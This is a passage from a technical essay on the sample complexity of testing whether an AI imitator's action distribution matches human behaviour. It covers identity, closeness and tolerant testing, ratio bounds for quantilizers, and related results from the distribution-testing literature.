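The square root of the logarithm comes from the birthday argument. Suppose again that people use either the whole menu or a random half of it. If they use half, m samples are all different with probability about e^(−m²/n), and such a batch doesn't help the tester tell the two cases apart. If this probability is more than 2δ, the tester must be wrong more than δ of the time in one of the cases. To avoid this, m must be at least about √(n · ln(1/(2δ))), which is about 3,600 samples from the menu when δ is one in a million.

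The collision count is a poor statistic at this level of confidence. If k samples land on the same action, they add k(k − 1)/2 collisions, so a rare coincidence can push the count over the threshold even when H is uniform. The optimal tester instead uses the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. Changing one of the m samples changes this distance by at most 1/m.

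Such a test can work with so few samples, although Batu and colleagues had suggested otherwise because the measured distance is far from the true one. In 100,000 samples from a uniform H, about 904,800 of the million actions never appear, so the observed frequencies are about 0.905 away from uniform. The measured distance rises when H is not uniform. If H belongs to the paired family with ε = 0.1, about 180 more actions fail to appear. The total number of missing actions has a standard deviation of about 65, so a tester with the right threshold can usually detect the increase.

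Small error probabilities matter most when developers test the imitator in many situations. To keep the chance of any wrong verdict across 1,000 situations below 1%, they could require δ = 10^-5 in each. In *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020) mention such corrections for multiple tests as a reason to study small δ. They also extend the analysis to closeness testing, where the requirement on a large domain grows with n^(2/3) instead of √n. For the menu, δ = 10^-5 takes about 3.4 × 10^5 samples per situation. The smaller δ adds relatively few samples to each situation, but the 1,000 situations together need about 340 million.

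### What a failure and a pass show

A rejection does not show how far apart H and M are. Suppose M is uniform over the menu and people's choices are too, except that they pick one favorite action 1% of the time. The total variation distance is about 0.01, well below ε = 0.1. Yet a batch of 100,000 samples would contain about 1,000 records of the favorite, and these alone would produce about 500,000 collisions, compared with the 5,000 expected if H equaled M. The tester would reject M almost every time.

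The developers could see from the records which action people favor and correct M. They would then need new samples to test the corrected model, because the guarantee applies only if M does not depend on the test samples. For the same reason, they cannot test M on the records they used to train it.

A perfect imitator can also fail if the records are not independent. Suppose 10,000 people contribute ten records each, and each person makes the same choice every time. Even if those choices are spread evenly over the menu, the repeats within each person's records produce 450,000 collisions. The tester would reject M because of these repeats, even though M gives every action the right probability.

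How strongly a pass supports the imitator depends on the test's error probabilities. If both are 1/3, a perfect imitator is at least twice as likely to pass as one that is ε or more away. A pass should therefore at least double the odds a developer gives to the imitator being perfect rather than that far away, but it may only double them. With δ = 10^-6, a pass multiplies those odds by about a million. A pass on too few samples is very weak evidence. For example, a collision test on 100 samples from the menu would nearly always accept a uniform M, even when people never use half of the actions.

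Even a reliable pass at ε = 0.1 is weak support for a quantilizer. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer needed an ε of at most 10^-6 to keep the risk of catastrophe to 10^-4. With that ε, √n/ε² for the menu is 10^15 samples, or about 125,000 choices from each of 8 billion people.

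## Testing when both distributions are seen only through samples

A tester needs closeness testing when the imitator returns actions but not their probabilities, as a model sold by an outside company might. Even the model's developers may be unable to compute M(a) if the model writes hidden reasoning before it replies, because the probability of a reply is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

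The tests for a known M used its probabilities to split common actions into more cells than rare ones. Without those probabilities, a tester has to learn from the samples which actions are common, and this takes more data. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of samples needed from each side is, up to a constant, the larger of

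n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε²

For the menu at ε = 0.1, the test needs about 2 × 10^5 samples from each side, twice the 10^5 human samples needed when M is known. For the 20-word replies, it needs about 5 × 10^54 from each side, compared with 10^42 human samples when M is known.

The √n/ε² term carries over from identity testing. Developers who know M's probabilities can always ignore them and draw samples from M instead, so testing without the probabilities takes at least as many samples. The two terms are equal when ε is n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for the menu and 10^-20 for the replies. Below that value, √n/ε² is larger, and testing a black box takes at most a constant factor more samples than testing a known M. For the menu, this includes the ε of 10^-6 that a quantilizer might need.

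### How common actions hide a mismatch

The n^(2/3) term comes from a pair of distributions that Chan and colleagues constructed. For the menu at ε = 0.1, the pair has about 194,000 common actions, which people and the imitator take with the same probabilities and which make up 90% of behavior. The other 10% of the time, people take one of 250,000 rare actions, and the imitator takes one of a different 250,000. The total variation distance is therefore 0.1, and a tester should reject.

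If the tester knew M's probabilities, 11 human samples would expose the mismatch more than two thirds of the time, because one human sample in ten would show an action that M never takes. But a tester with only samples can't distinguish an action that M never takes from one that M sometimes takes but that hasn't appeared in the samples yet.

A test can still count matches, which are pairs of one human sample and one imitator sample that show the same action. With 10,000 samples from each side, the common actions produce about 418 matches on average. If the imitator used the same rare actions as people, those would add about four more. The number of matches on common actions varies by about 20 between experiments, so nobody would notice if those four were missing.

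At this sample size, the tester can't set aside the common actions and look only at the rest, because the samples don't show which actions are common. Each common action is about 12 times as likely as a rare one, but it appears in less than 5% of batches of 10,000, and when it does appear, it usually appears once, as a rare action would.

A rough calculation gives the exponents. Suppose the tester has s samples from each side. Common actions most obscure a mismatch among rare ones when each common action has a probability of about 1/s. Much likelier actions would appear often enough for the tester to identify them, and much less likely ones would produce fewer chance matches. At 1/s, common actions produce about s matches, give or take about √s. Rare actions would add about s²ε²/n matches if the two sides agreed on them, so a mismatch becomes detectable when s²ε²/n reaches √s, at s = n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

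The difficulty depends heavily on that choice of probability. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, consider distributions in which every action has probability about 1/n or about some larger value x. Their tester adapts to the data and needs fewer samples than the worst case unless x is close to ε^(4/3)/n^(2/3).

### A test that reaches the bound

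The distance between the two sets of observed frequencies is a poor test statistic when most actions appear once or not at all, because two batches from the same distribution then share few actions and look far apart.

Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, found this problem in real text. They drew 1,000 two-word phrases beginning with "wolf" from Google's collection of scanned books and compared them with smaller batches. Some batches held more "wolf" phrases, and others held phrases drawn only from the 100 most common ones beginning with "fox". Over much of the range of batch sizes, the observed frequencies in the original "wolf" sample were as far from those in a smaller "wolf" batch as from those in a "fox" batch.

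Chan and colleagues use a different statistic. Let X(a) be the number of times action a appears among m human samples, and Y(a) the number of times it appears among m imitator samples. The tester computes

Z = Σ [(X(a) − Y(a))² − X(a) − Y(a)] / (X(a) + Y(a))

over all actions that appear at least once, and rejects if Z is more than a constant times √m.

The squared difference alone would be misleading because its average is positive even when M is perfect. Suppose an action a appears X(a) + Y(a) = j times in total. If H(a) = M(a), each appearance is equally likely to have come from people or from the imitator, like a fair coin toss. The squared difference between heads and tails in j tosses averages j, so subtracting X(a) + Y(a) brings the average to zero.

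For example, an action that appears twice in total contributes −1 if it appears once in the human sample and once in the imitator's, and +1 if it appears twice in the same sample. If the imitator is perfect, these outcomes are equally likely, so the average contribution is zero. If only people take the action, the contribution is always +1. An action that appears once contributes zero, because a single appearance is no evidence of agreement or disagreement.

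In general, an action that appears j times contributes an average of

(j − 1) · ((H(a) − M(a))/(H(a) + M(a)))²

which is never negative, so mismatches on different actions can't cancel one another. Dividing by X(a) + Y(a) limits the noise. When H(a) = M(a), the variance of an action's contribution stays below 2 however often the action appears. Without the division, the variance would grow with the square of the count, and a few very common actions could swamp everything else.

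Both terms of the bound follow from comparing the average of Z with its standard deviation. If the distance is at least ε, Z averages at least 4m²ε²/(4n + 2m). If M is perfect, Z averages zero and its standard deviation is at most √(2 min(m, n)). When m is well below n, the tester therefore needs m²ε²/n to exceed roughly √m, which requires m to be roughly n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). When m is above n, it needs mε² to exceed roughly √n, which requires m to be roughly √n/ε².

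On the hard pair for the menu, with 50,000 samples from each side, Z averages about 100 with a standard deviation of about 130, so the test is little better than guessing. With 215,000 samples from each side, Z averages about 1,800 with a standard deviation of about 380, and the test is almost always right.

In the experiment with phrases, a version of this statistic clearly separated "wolf" from "fox", which the observed frequencies had failed to do. Bhattacharya and Valiant also found that it was higher for pairs of similar words, such as "almost" and "nearly", than for two batches of the same word.

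The tester in the 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses samples to estimate how much to subtract. It draws two batches from people and two from the imitator. It adds up the differences between human and imitator counts, then subtracts the differences between the two human batches and between the two imitator batches. If the imitator is perfect, all four batches come from the same distribution and the total averages zero. A single sample can change the total by at most 2, so the total is very unlikely to land far from its average. Reducing the error probability to δ multiplies the n^(2/3) term by only the cube root of ln(1/δ), which is about 2.4 when δ is one in a million.

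### The first lower bound and its repair

When Batu and colleagues introduced closeness testing in 2000, they claimed a lower bound on the order of n^(2/3) samples for a fixed ε, nearly matching the number their own test used. In the journal version, they acknowledge that their proof had gaps and credit Paul Valiant's *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions* with the correct proof. According to a footnote, Warren Smith, a coauthor, wanted to replace the faulty proofs with his own in 2000 but was outvoted 4–1.

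Much of the original argument survived, including the hard pair of distributions, which share their common actions but have separate rare ones, and the proof that the names of the actions don't help a tester in the worst case. Any valid tester must still work if someone renames all the actions at random, so it can rely only on what Batu and colleagues call the fingerprint, which is the number of actions that appear i times in one batch and j times in the other, for each i and j.

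The 2000 paper failed to prove the remaining step, that the fingerprint looks almost the same whether or not the rare actions agree. The rough calculation covers only one feature of the fingerprint, the number of matches, and a better tester might combine many others.

Valiant's method covers the whole fingerprint at once. For a tester with k samples from each side, it compares the two cases through the sums

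Σ (k·H(a))^r · (k·M(a))^s

for all whole numbers r and s. With r = s = 1, the sum is the expected number of matches. If every action has a probability of at most 1/(1000k), and the two cases differ very little in these sums relative to the sums' square roots, no tester can reliably tell the cases apart.

Chan and colleagues applied this result to their hard pair. When r or s is zero, the sum involves only one of the two distributions, and it is the same in both cases because H and M contain the same list of probabilities, attached to different actions. The other sums differ only by the contribution of the rare actions, which is too small to matter until k reaches the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

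Their result also settled how the number of samples needed depends on ε. The earlier test of Batu and colleagues used on the order of n^(2/3)·log(n)/ε^(8/3) samples, while the lower bound from Valiant's method was n^(2/3)/ε^(2/3). For the menu at ε = 0.1, with the constants set to one, those bounds left a range of 46,000 to 64 million samples.

The older test needed so many samples partly because it first estimated the probabilities of the common actions and then counted collisions among the rest. Chan and colleagues calculated that even the best version of this two-step approach would take n^(2/3)/ε² samples, or a million for the menu, and concluded that an optimal test had to work more directly. Diakonikolas and Kane later showed that a test can rely on collisions and still reach the optimal bound. Their test does this by splitting up the common actions without estimating their probabilities.

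### Trading imitator samples for human ones

Their method can also reduce the number of human samples needed. The tester first takes k samples from the imitator. It gives every action one cell, plus another for each time the action appeared in those k samples. It then assigns each new sample, human or imitator, to a random cell of its action. As with the refund clerks, splitting does not change the total variation distance. But it spreads common actions over several cells, so two imitator samples land in the same cell with an average probability of at most 1/k. A collision test on the cells then needs on the order of n/(√k·ε²) samples from each side.

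The first k samples all come from the imitator, which can produce them cheaply. With m imitator samples, where m is at least n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), the number of human samples needed is on the order of the larger of

n/(√m·ε²) and √n/ε²

Until the second term takes over, halving the human data takes four times as many imitator samples. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Example | Imitator samples | Human samples |
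|---|---|---|
| Menu | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^5 |
| Menu | 5 × 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^5 |
| Menu | 10^6 or more | 10^5 |
| 20-word replies | 5 × 10^54 | 5 × 10^54 |
| 20-word replies | 10^60 | 10^52 |
| 20-word replies | 10^70 | 10^47 |
| 20-word replies | 10^80 or more | 10^42 |

Bhattacharya and Valiant found this trade-off first, but their test works only when ε is above n^(−1/12), which is about 0.32 for the menu. Diakonikolas and Kane's test works for every ε.

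Bhattacharya and Valiant also proved that no test can do better. Their proof uses common actions with a probability of 1/m each, which is about the highest probability that m imitator samples can't reveal. With a larger m, these actions are less common, so they produce fewer collisions among the human samples and hide less of a mismatch among the rare actions. With h human samples, the number of collisions from the common actions varies by roughly h/√m. A mismatch among the rare actions adds about h²ε²/n collisions, which exceeds that variation once h is around n/(√m·ε²).

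Once m reaches n, more imitator samples no longer reduce the number of human samples needed. Even with unlimited imitator samples, the developers would only learn M's exact probabilities, and the problem would then be identity testing, which needs √n/ε² human samples. Perhaps surprisingly, n imitator samples are enough to reach that number, even though estimating M to within ε would take about n/ε², or 10^8 for the menu, because the tester only needs a rough idea of which actions are common.

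For the menu, an outside auditor who can query the model a million times therefore needs about as much human data as the model's developers do.

With the replies, though, the imitator can't supply enough samples either. In closeness testing, the two distributions are interchangeable, so each side must provide at least √n/ε² samples, however many the other provides. Even a tester who knew the exact probability of every human reply would need 10^42 replies from the imitator, which would take about 3 × 10^22 years at a trillion replies per second.

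The trade-off matters most for replies of intermediate length. With five-word replies, n is 10^20, and a test with equal batches would need about 5 × 10^14 human replies. Public text could supply only 6 × 10^13 replies of that length, even if all of it were relevant. To make do with that many human replies, the developers would need about 3 × 10^16 replies from the imitator, roughly a year of output at a billion replies per second.

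## Accepting an imitator that is close but not identical

An ordinary tester may reject an imitator that differs from H at all, and every learned imitator does. Suppose people choose evenly from the menu of a million actions and a model tallies 100 million of their choices. Each action turns up about 100 times, give or take 10, so the model's total variation distance from H is about 0.04.

Users of a tolerant tester choose a tolerated mismatch τ, smaller than ε. With probability at least 2/3, the tester must accept any M whose total variation distance from H is at most τ, and reject any M whose distance is at least ε. Setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary test. A tester that can estimate the distance accurately enough can meet both conditions by comparing its estimate with the midpoint between τ and ε.

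### The cost of tolerance

Paul Valiant, whose proof had repaired the lower bound for closeness testing, worked out the cost with Gregory Valiant for the case where τ is a fixed fraction of ε, such as half. The construction in Valiant and Valiant (2010), *A CLT and tight lower bounds for estimating entropy*, implies that a tolerant tester needs on the order of n/log n samples. A year later, Valiant and Valiant (2011), in *The Power of Linear Estimators*, showed how to estimate the distance to within ε from

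n/(ε² log n)

samples of each distribution. The lower bound was tight only for a fixed ε. For smaller values it gave n/(ε log n), which at ε = 0.1 is a tenth of what the method used. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, closed the gap by proving that the ε² is necessary.

With constants set to one, natural logarithms and ε = 0.1, the running examples need:

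| Task | Menu | 20-word replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, M known | 10^5 | 10^42 |
| Ordinary test, both sampled | 2 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^54 |
| Tolerant test, τ = ε/2 | 7 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^79 |
| Learning H | 10^8 | 10^82 |

For the menu, a tolerant test requires about 70 times as many samples as an ordinary test of a known M. For the replies, tolerance eliminates nearly all of the savings in samples that testing had over learning. If replies had no maximum length, n would be infinite, and *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no fixed number of samples would be enough to learn every H.

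Developers able to collect 7 million records might prefer to collect 100 million and learn H. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) points out that n/ε² samples are enough to estimate the probability of every event at once, and therefore to estimate the distance from H to any candidate. The developers could reuse the same records for every new version of the imitator, including versions trained on those records, whereas an ordinary test needs fresh samples each time.

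### Why near and far distributions can look alike

Suppose M is uniform over the menu. A tester can then work from the fingerprint of the human batch alone, meaning how many actions appear once, twice, three times and so on. Consider two possibilities for H:

- People choose evenly from a random half of the menu. H is 0.5 away from M.
- A random 1% of the actions are each about 11 times as likely as the average, and the others are each about 10% less likely than the average. H is 0.1 away from M.

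A tester with τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 must reject the first imitator and accept the second. Two human samples collide with probability 2/n in both cases, so counting collisions can't distinguish them. The tester has to look for three samples of the same action. A batch of 20,000 samples should contain, on average, about 5 such triples in the first case and 18 in the second.

A more careful choice of distributions would make the triples agree as well, and the tester would then need quadruples. Pairs start to appear at around n^(1/2) samples, triples at n^(2/3) and quadruples at n^(3/4), so each further agreement brings the number of samples needed closer to n. The moments of H have to agree, because the k-th moment, which is the average of (n·H(a))^k over all actions, determines how many k-fold matches to expect.

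A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a near and a far distribution have the same first L moments but stay a fixed distance apart. Then some actions must be about L² times as likely as the average action, so each appears about sL²/n times in s samples. The matching moments hide the difference between the distributions only while this count is below about L, so s can be at most about n/L. L must be about log n, because with fewer matching moments, some of the n actions would appear often enough to reveal the difference.

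Valiant and Valiant took their probabilities from the roots of a polynomial P. If P has degree d and its roots are all different, the sum of x^i/P′(x) over the roots is zero for every i up to d − 2. The roots where P′ is positive give the probabilities for one distribution, and the roots where it is negative give them for the other. With suitable weights, the expected number of actions seen i times is then almost exactly the same for both. The counts could still vary differently around these averages, so Valiant and Valiant also proved a central limit theorem for the whole fingerprint, which implies that the two fingerprints have nearly the same distribution. No tester can therefore reliably tell the two original distributions apart.

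The theorem's constants are small. It rules out testers with (φ/32)·n/log n samples, where φ is below 1/4 and a smaller φ brings the near distribution closer to uniform. With φ = 0.1, this is about 200 samples for the menu, fewer than the ordinary lower bound requires. The menu's figure of 7 million therefore indicates how the number of samples needed grows, but the actual number could be very different. For the replies, the same φ gives about 10^75 samples, so the constants make no practical difference.

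Polynomials also explain how an estimator can need fewer samples than learning the distributions would. The quantity |H(a) − M(a)| has a kink where the two probabilities are equal, and observed frequencies overestimate it there because random error in either direction counts as distance. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, replace the kink with a polynomial, which can be estimated from samples without bias. With s samples, their estimator is about as accurate as comparing observed frequencies from s·ln s samples.

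### Which mismatches a cheap test can ignore

Total variation distance is only one way to say that an imitator is nearly right. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright worked out the cost for several others. The squared Hellinger distance is ½·Σ (√H(a) − √M(a))², the ℓ2 distance is the square root of Σ (H(a) − M(a))², and the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (H(a) − M(a))²/M(a)

In each row of the table, the tester must reject if the total variation distance is at least ε. The n/log n entries are for a fixed ε.

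| The tester must accept if | M known | Both sampled |
|---|---|---|
| M equals H | √n/ε² | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² |
| ℓ2 distance is at most about ε/√n | √n/ε² | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² |
| χ² is at most ε²/4 | √n/ε² | n/log n |
| KL divergence from H to M is at most ε²/4 | n/log n | n/log n |
| Hellinger distance is at most ε/(2√2) | n/log n | n/log n |
| Total variation distance is at most ε/2 | n/log n | n/log n |

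If M is known, chi-squared tolerance requires no extra samples. Suppose M is uniform over the menu, but people take half of the actions 5% more often than M predicts and the other half 5% less often. The total variation distance is 0.025 and χ² is 0.0025, exactly the limit for ε = 0.1. In 100,000 samples, the mismatch adds about 12 collisions to the expected 5,000, so a tester that rejects above 5,100 will usually accept.

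The people who picked one favorite action 1% of the time were closer to M, at a distance of 0.01, but they produced about 500,000 collisions. Their χ² is about 100, because the favorite is 10,000 times as likely as M predicts and the formula squares the gap. Their KL divergence is only 0.08, because it uses the logarithm of that ratio. A KL-tolerant tester has to accept some distributions this lopsided, which raises the number of samples it needs to the order of n/log n. Daskalakis and colleagues found this increase a bit surprising, since the two divergences nearly agree (up to a constant factor) when every ratio is close to 1.

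When both distributions are available only through samples, chi-squared tolerance also requires at least on the order of n/log n samples. In the proof, the tester forms two mixtures, one with two thirds of its samples from the first source and one third from the second, and the other with the proportions reversed. No action is more than twice as likely under one mixture as under the other, so χ² between the mixtures stays within a constant factor of the squared Hellinger distance. A chi-squared-tolerant tester that needed fewer samples would therefore give a Hellinger-tolerant tester that also needed fewer, which the n/log n bound rules out. For the menu, an outside auditor could probably avoid this requirement by querying the imitator enough to estimate its probabilities accurately, which uses no human data.

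Even with M known, the imitator needs enough training data to bring its χ² down to ε²/4. A model that tallies s records has a χ² of about n/s, so it needs 4n/ε² training records, or 4 × 10^8 for the menu. The test then needs only 10^5 more records. A model that can infer the probability of one action from records of others might need far fewer training records.

Daskalakis and colleagues also consider testers that must reject at a given Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive than total variation distance to actions that people never take. If M puts probability δ on such actions, the squared Hellinger distance is at least δ/2. With M known, the tester needs √n divided by the squared distance, or 2√n/δ samples. For the quantilizer that needed an error of at most 10^-6, this is 2 × 10^9 human choices from the menu, compared with 10^15 for total variation distance.

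That saving is large, but it applies only to catastrophes that people never cause. The tester is also guaranteed to accept M only if χ² is below about 5 × 10^-7, and a model that tallies records would need 2 × 10^12 of them to get that close. If M is a closed system, rejecting by Hellinger distance takes the smaller of n^(3/4)/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) samples, which is about 3 million samples for the menu at a Hellinger distance of 0.1.

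### Small tolerances

Between τ = 0 and τ = ε/2, the cost rises gradually. For a known M, Canonne and colleagues proved that it is, up to a single factor of log n,

√n/ε² + (n/log n)·max(τ/ε², (τ/ε²)²)

When both distributions are sampled, the first term becomes the usual cost of closeness testing and the second stays the same.

The number of samples needed depends on τ/ε² rather than τ/ε. Accepting at τ = 0.001 and rejecting at ε = 0.01 takes about 100 times as many samples from the menu as accepting at τ = 0.01 and rejecting at ε = 0.1, even though τ/ε is the same in both cases.

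The tolerance τ can be as large as the smaller of 1/√n and ε/n^(1/4) without raising the order of the sample size. For the menu at ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.001, ten times what earlier work had established. A τ of 0.01 takes between 1.7 × 10^5 and 1.1 × 10^6 samples, and a τ of 0.05 takes between 1.9 × 10^6 and 2.5 × 10^7. For the replies, the limit is 10^-40, and a τ of 0.01 takes at least 5 × 10^77 samples. Users of the test that Canonne and colleagues propose don't need to know τ. They set ε and the number of samples, which determine how large a τ the test tolerates.

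The choice of statistic can also affect how large a mismatch a test tolerates. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by particle physics, where researchers compare collision data with simulations they know to be slightly off. In a model where each of d measurements has normal noise, summing the squares of the measurements and summing their absolute values detect a mismatch equally well. But the sum of absolute values tolerates a mismatch d^(1/4) times as large, or about 32 times for a million measurements.

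For a quantilizer, however, tolerance in total variation distance may be the wrong kind of tolerance, because a tester with τ = 0.01 has to accept the earlier imitator that put 1% of its probability on a catastrophic action.

### When the closest imitator is the wrong one

The mismatches so far came from too little data, but some imitators lack the ability to match people however much data they have. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can fail just as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks successfully.

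We would presumably want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Here is how three robots compare with the person:

| Robot | Total variation distance | KL divergence from robot to human | Ratio bound K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Succeeds slowly 95% of the time | 0.95 | infinite | none |
| Always succeeds slowly | 1 | infinite | none |

People fail 5% of the time, so the KL divergence for a robot that always fails is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, the divergence is infinite, because people never take 10 seconds. Total variation distance ranks the first two robots equally and gives last place to the robot that never drops a block.

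Taking the KL divergence in the other direction, from human to robot, is closer to how developers train predictive models, but it doesn't help. It is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever succeeds quickly. If a robot succeeded quickly 1% of the time, the divergence would be 4.2 nats if it failed the rest of the time and 4.3 nats if it mostly succeeded slowly. Slow successes don't lower the divergence because people never succeed slowly.

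Christiano concludes that developers have no guarantee that an imitator "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and shouldn't want one. These measures depend only on the probabilities of actions, so they don't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. The person never stacks the blocks slowly or throws them at someone, so the KL divergence from robot to human is infinite if the robot does either.

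One could accept the verdict. The robot that always fails is useless, but its expected harm is at most 20 times the person's, and a safety argument based on imitation never covered behavior that people don't show. This defense works for blocks, where failure does little harm. It would be less reassuring for a robot surgeon that reproduced only the 5% of operations that went wrong.

Another option is to record less. If we record only whether the stack stood, a slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time matches the person perfectly. But leaving out the time means assuming that differences in speed are harmless, and the quantilizer's guarantee was meant to cover harms that nobody had thought of.

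Christiano's fallback is to maximize an objective, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. He calls this sensible and the only response that we really understand, but it brings back the problems of maximization that made imitation attractive.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a partial solution in which the person changes their behavior instead. An evaluator, itself an AI system, tries to distinguish the person's work from the robot's. The person must complete the task while trying to pass for the robot, and the robot tries to pass for the person. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly, which the robot could then copy exactly. Nothing in the process rewards the robot for its effect on the world, and a catastrophic action would let the evaluator identify the robot, provided the evaluator recognized the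 catastrophe.

The scheme works only where the two sets of abilities overlap. If the person can move only by walking and the robot only by crawling, the robot never learns to move. The scheme also changes H, so developers could not test the match with their old records. They would need new samples from people stacking blocks slowly so that the robot could imitate them.

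## Why probability-ratio bounds cannot be certified from samples

The tests so far bound the total variation distance between M and H, but a quantilizer's guarantee is strongest when M meets a ratio bound, M(a) ≤ K·H(a) for every action a. A single action can break that bound, even one so rare that it never appears in the data, so no fixed number of samples can certify any K for every possible imitator.

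### An action too rare to appear

Suppose a company sells an imitator M as a closed system. Either M equals H, or M has moved a small probability η onto an action a that no person would take. In the second case M(a)/H(a) is infinite, so M fails the bound for every K. But m samples from M all miss a with probability (1 − η)^m. If η is 10^-10, a billion samples miss it about 90% of the time, and they look just like samples from a perfect imitator. Human data doesn't help, because H is the same in both cases.

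A tester can be valid only if the batches in the two cases are at least 1/3 apart in total variation distance. With m samples, they are at most 1 − (1 − η)^m apart, so the tester needs at least about 0.4/η samples. For any number of samples the developers choose, the tester fails if η is small enough.

If the developers know M exactly, the same problem appears in the human data. For an action with M(a) = η, they have to check that people take it with probability at least η/K. If the action is missing from the human samples, people may never take it, or they may take it with probability η and the batch may have been too small. Ruling out the first possibility takes at least about 0.4/η human samples. Language models normally give every string nonzero probability. With 10^80 possible replies, the least likely one has probability at most 10^-80, so the check needs at least 4 × 10^79 human replies.

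Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved a similar result for software that publishes statistics about a database. Such software satisfies pure differential privacy if changing one person's record never changes the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor. No finite number of samples can verify this ratio bound, even if the tester also knows the average output for each database. They also proved that if r samples are enough to verify a privacy guarantee, then whenever the software clearly violates it, r samples are enough to tell some pair of databases apart. A guarantee therefore takes many samples to verify if software can clearly violate it while every pair of databases still takes many samples to tell apart.

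Auditors can still look for violations of the bound. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a test that detected faulty privacy software with fewer samples than earlier methods, which had needed millions for some of the faults. Finding a violation is good evidence against the software, but an audit that finds none may have missed one among outputs too rare to appear in its sample.

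### KL divergence

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that no finite number of samples can test a limit on KL divergence either, even though KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all actions instead of taking the largest. Their proof needs only two outcomes. Suppose an imitation shop clerk always grants refunds, while real clerks either do the same or refuse with probability δ. The KL divergence from people to the imitator is zero in the first case and infinite in the second, however small δ is. Distinguishing the cases takes on the order of 1/δ samples. If real clerks always grant refunds and the imitator may refuse, the same argument applies to the divergence from the imitator to people.

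Estimating the KL divergence is no easier. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator is consistent over all pairs of distributions. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives the intuition that a tiny change in the distributions can make the divergence infinite while barely affecting the samples.

Both papers avoid the difficulty by assuming a ratio bound in advance. If M(a) ≤ K·H(a) for every action, estimating the divergence from M to H takes on the order of n/ln n imitator samples and K·n/ln n human samples. For the menu with K = 2, that is about 7 × 10^4 imitator samples and 1.4 × 10^5 human samples. Collecting that many is feasible, but the method assumes the condition that the developers wanted to certify.

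Developers of language models usually measure cross-entropy, the average of −ln M(a) over human samples. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that cross-entropy can be estimated from data and is an upper bound on the KL divergence from people to the model. But it barely rises when an imitator makes the errors that matter for a quantilizer. Moving 1% of the imitator's probability onto a catastrophic action, taken proportionally from all other actions, raises cross-entropy by only 0.01 nats.

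### One overestimated action among n

These arguments rely on arbitrarily small probabilities. If the probabilities have a lower bound, a finite number of samples is enough, but that number is still large. Suppose H is uniform over n actions and the tester knows this. The imitator is a closed system that either matches H or gives one unknown action probability K/n and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other actions.

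*Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (Adibi and Krysta, 2026) uses this pair to study min-entropy, which is −ln of the largest probability in a distribution. Adibi and Krysta state their theorem for K below 1.5, but the calculation works for any K up to n. The calculation follows the same plan as Paninski's bound for uniformity testing, except that the randomness comes from the position of one action instead of the coin flips.

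Let M_j be the imitator that overestimates action j. The chi-squared divergence between the batches in the two cases depends on two positions, i and j, each chosen at random:

1 + χ² = E over i, j of [n · Σ M_i(a)·M_j(a)]^m

If i and j are the same, the expression in brackets equals 1 + (K − 1)²/(n − 1). If they differ, it equals 1 − (K − 1)²/(n − 1)², which is at most 1. The positions coincide with probability 1/n, so

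χ² ≤ (1/n) · exp(m(K − 1)²/(n − 1))

A valid tester needs χ² to be at least 4/9, which requires

m ≥ (n − 1) · ln(4n/9)/(K − 1)²

The number of samples required is therefore on the order of n·ln n for any fixed K, and n·ln n/(K − 1)² when K is near 1. With the constant set to one, K = 2 requires about 1.4 × 10^7 samples for the menu and 2 × 10^82 for the 20-word replies. With K = 1.1, the menu requires about 1.4 × 10^9.

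The logarithm appears because the tester does not know which action to watch. If the tester knew, about 3 million samples would be enough to tell whether M had doubled that action's probability on the menu. Otherwise, the tester has to distinguish one doubled action from a million others whose counts vary by chance. In 1.4 × 10^7 samples, an ordinary action appears 14 times on average and the doubled one 28 times, but about 600 ordinary actions will also appear 28 times or more.

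With 5 × 10^7 samples, an ordinary action appears 50 times on average and the doubled action 100 times. A tester that rejects when any action appears at least 90 times raises a false alarm about 20% of the time and misses the doubled action about 15% of the time. The lower bound is therefore close to what a simple test achieves.

The total variation distance in this example is (K − 1)/n, or 10^-6 for the menu with K = 2. A total variation test at ε = 0.1 would almost always accept the imitator. Setting ε to 10^-6 would let the test detect this error, but the test would then need 10^15 samples, because it would also have to detect errors of the same total size spread over many actions.

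Adibi and Krysta's result corrected an earlier claim that estimating min-entropy takes only n/log n samples. That claim relied on Valiant and Valiant's method, which estimates how many actions have each probability. Doubling one of a million equal probabilities barely changes these counts, but it doubles the maximum.

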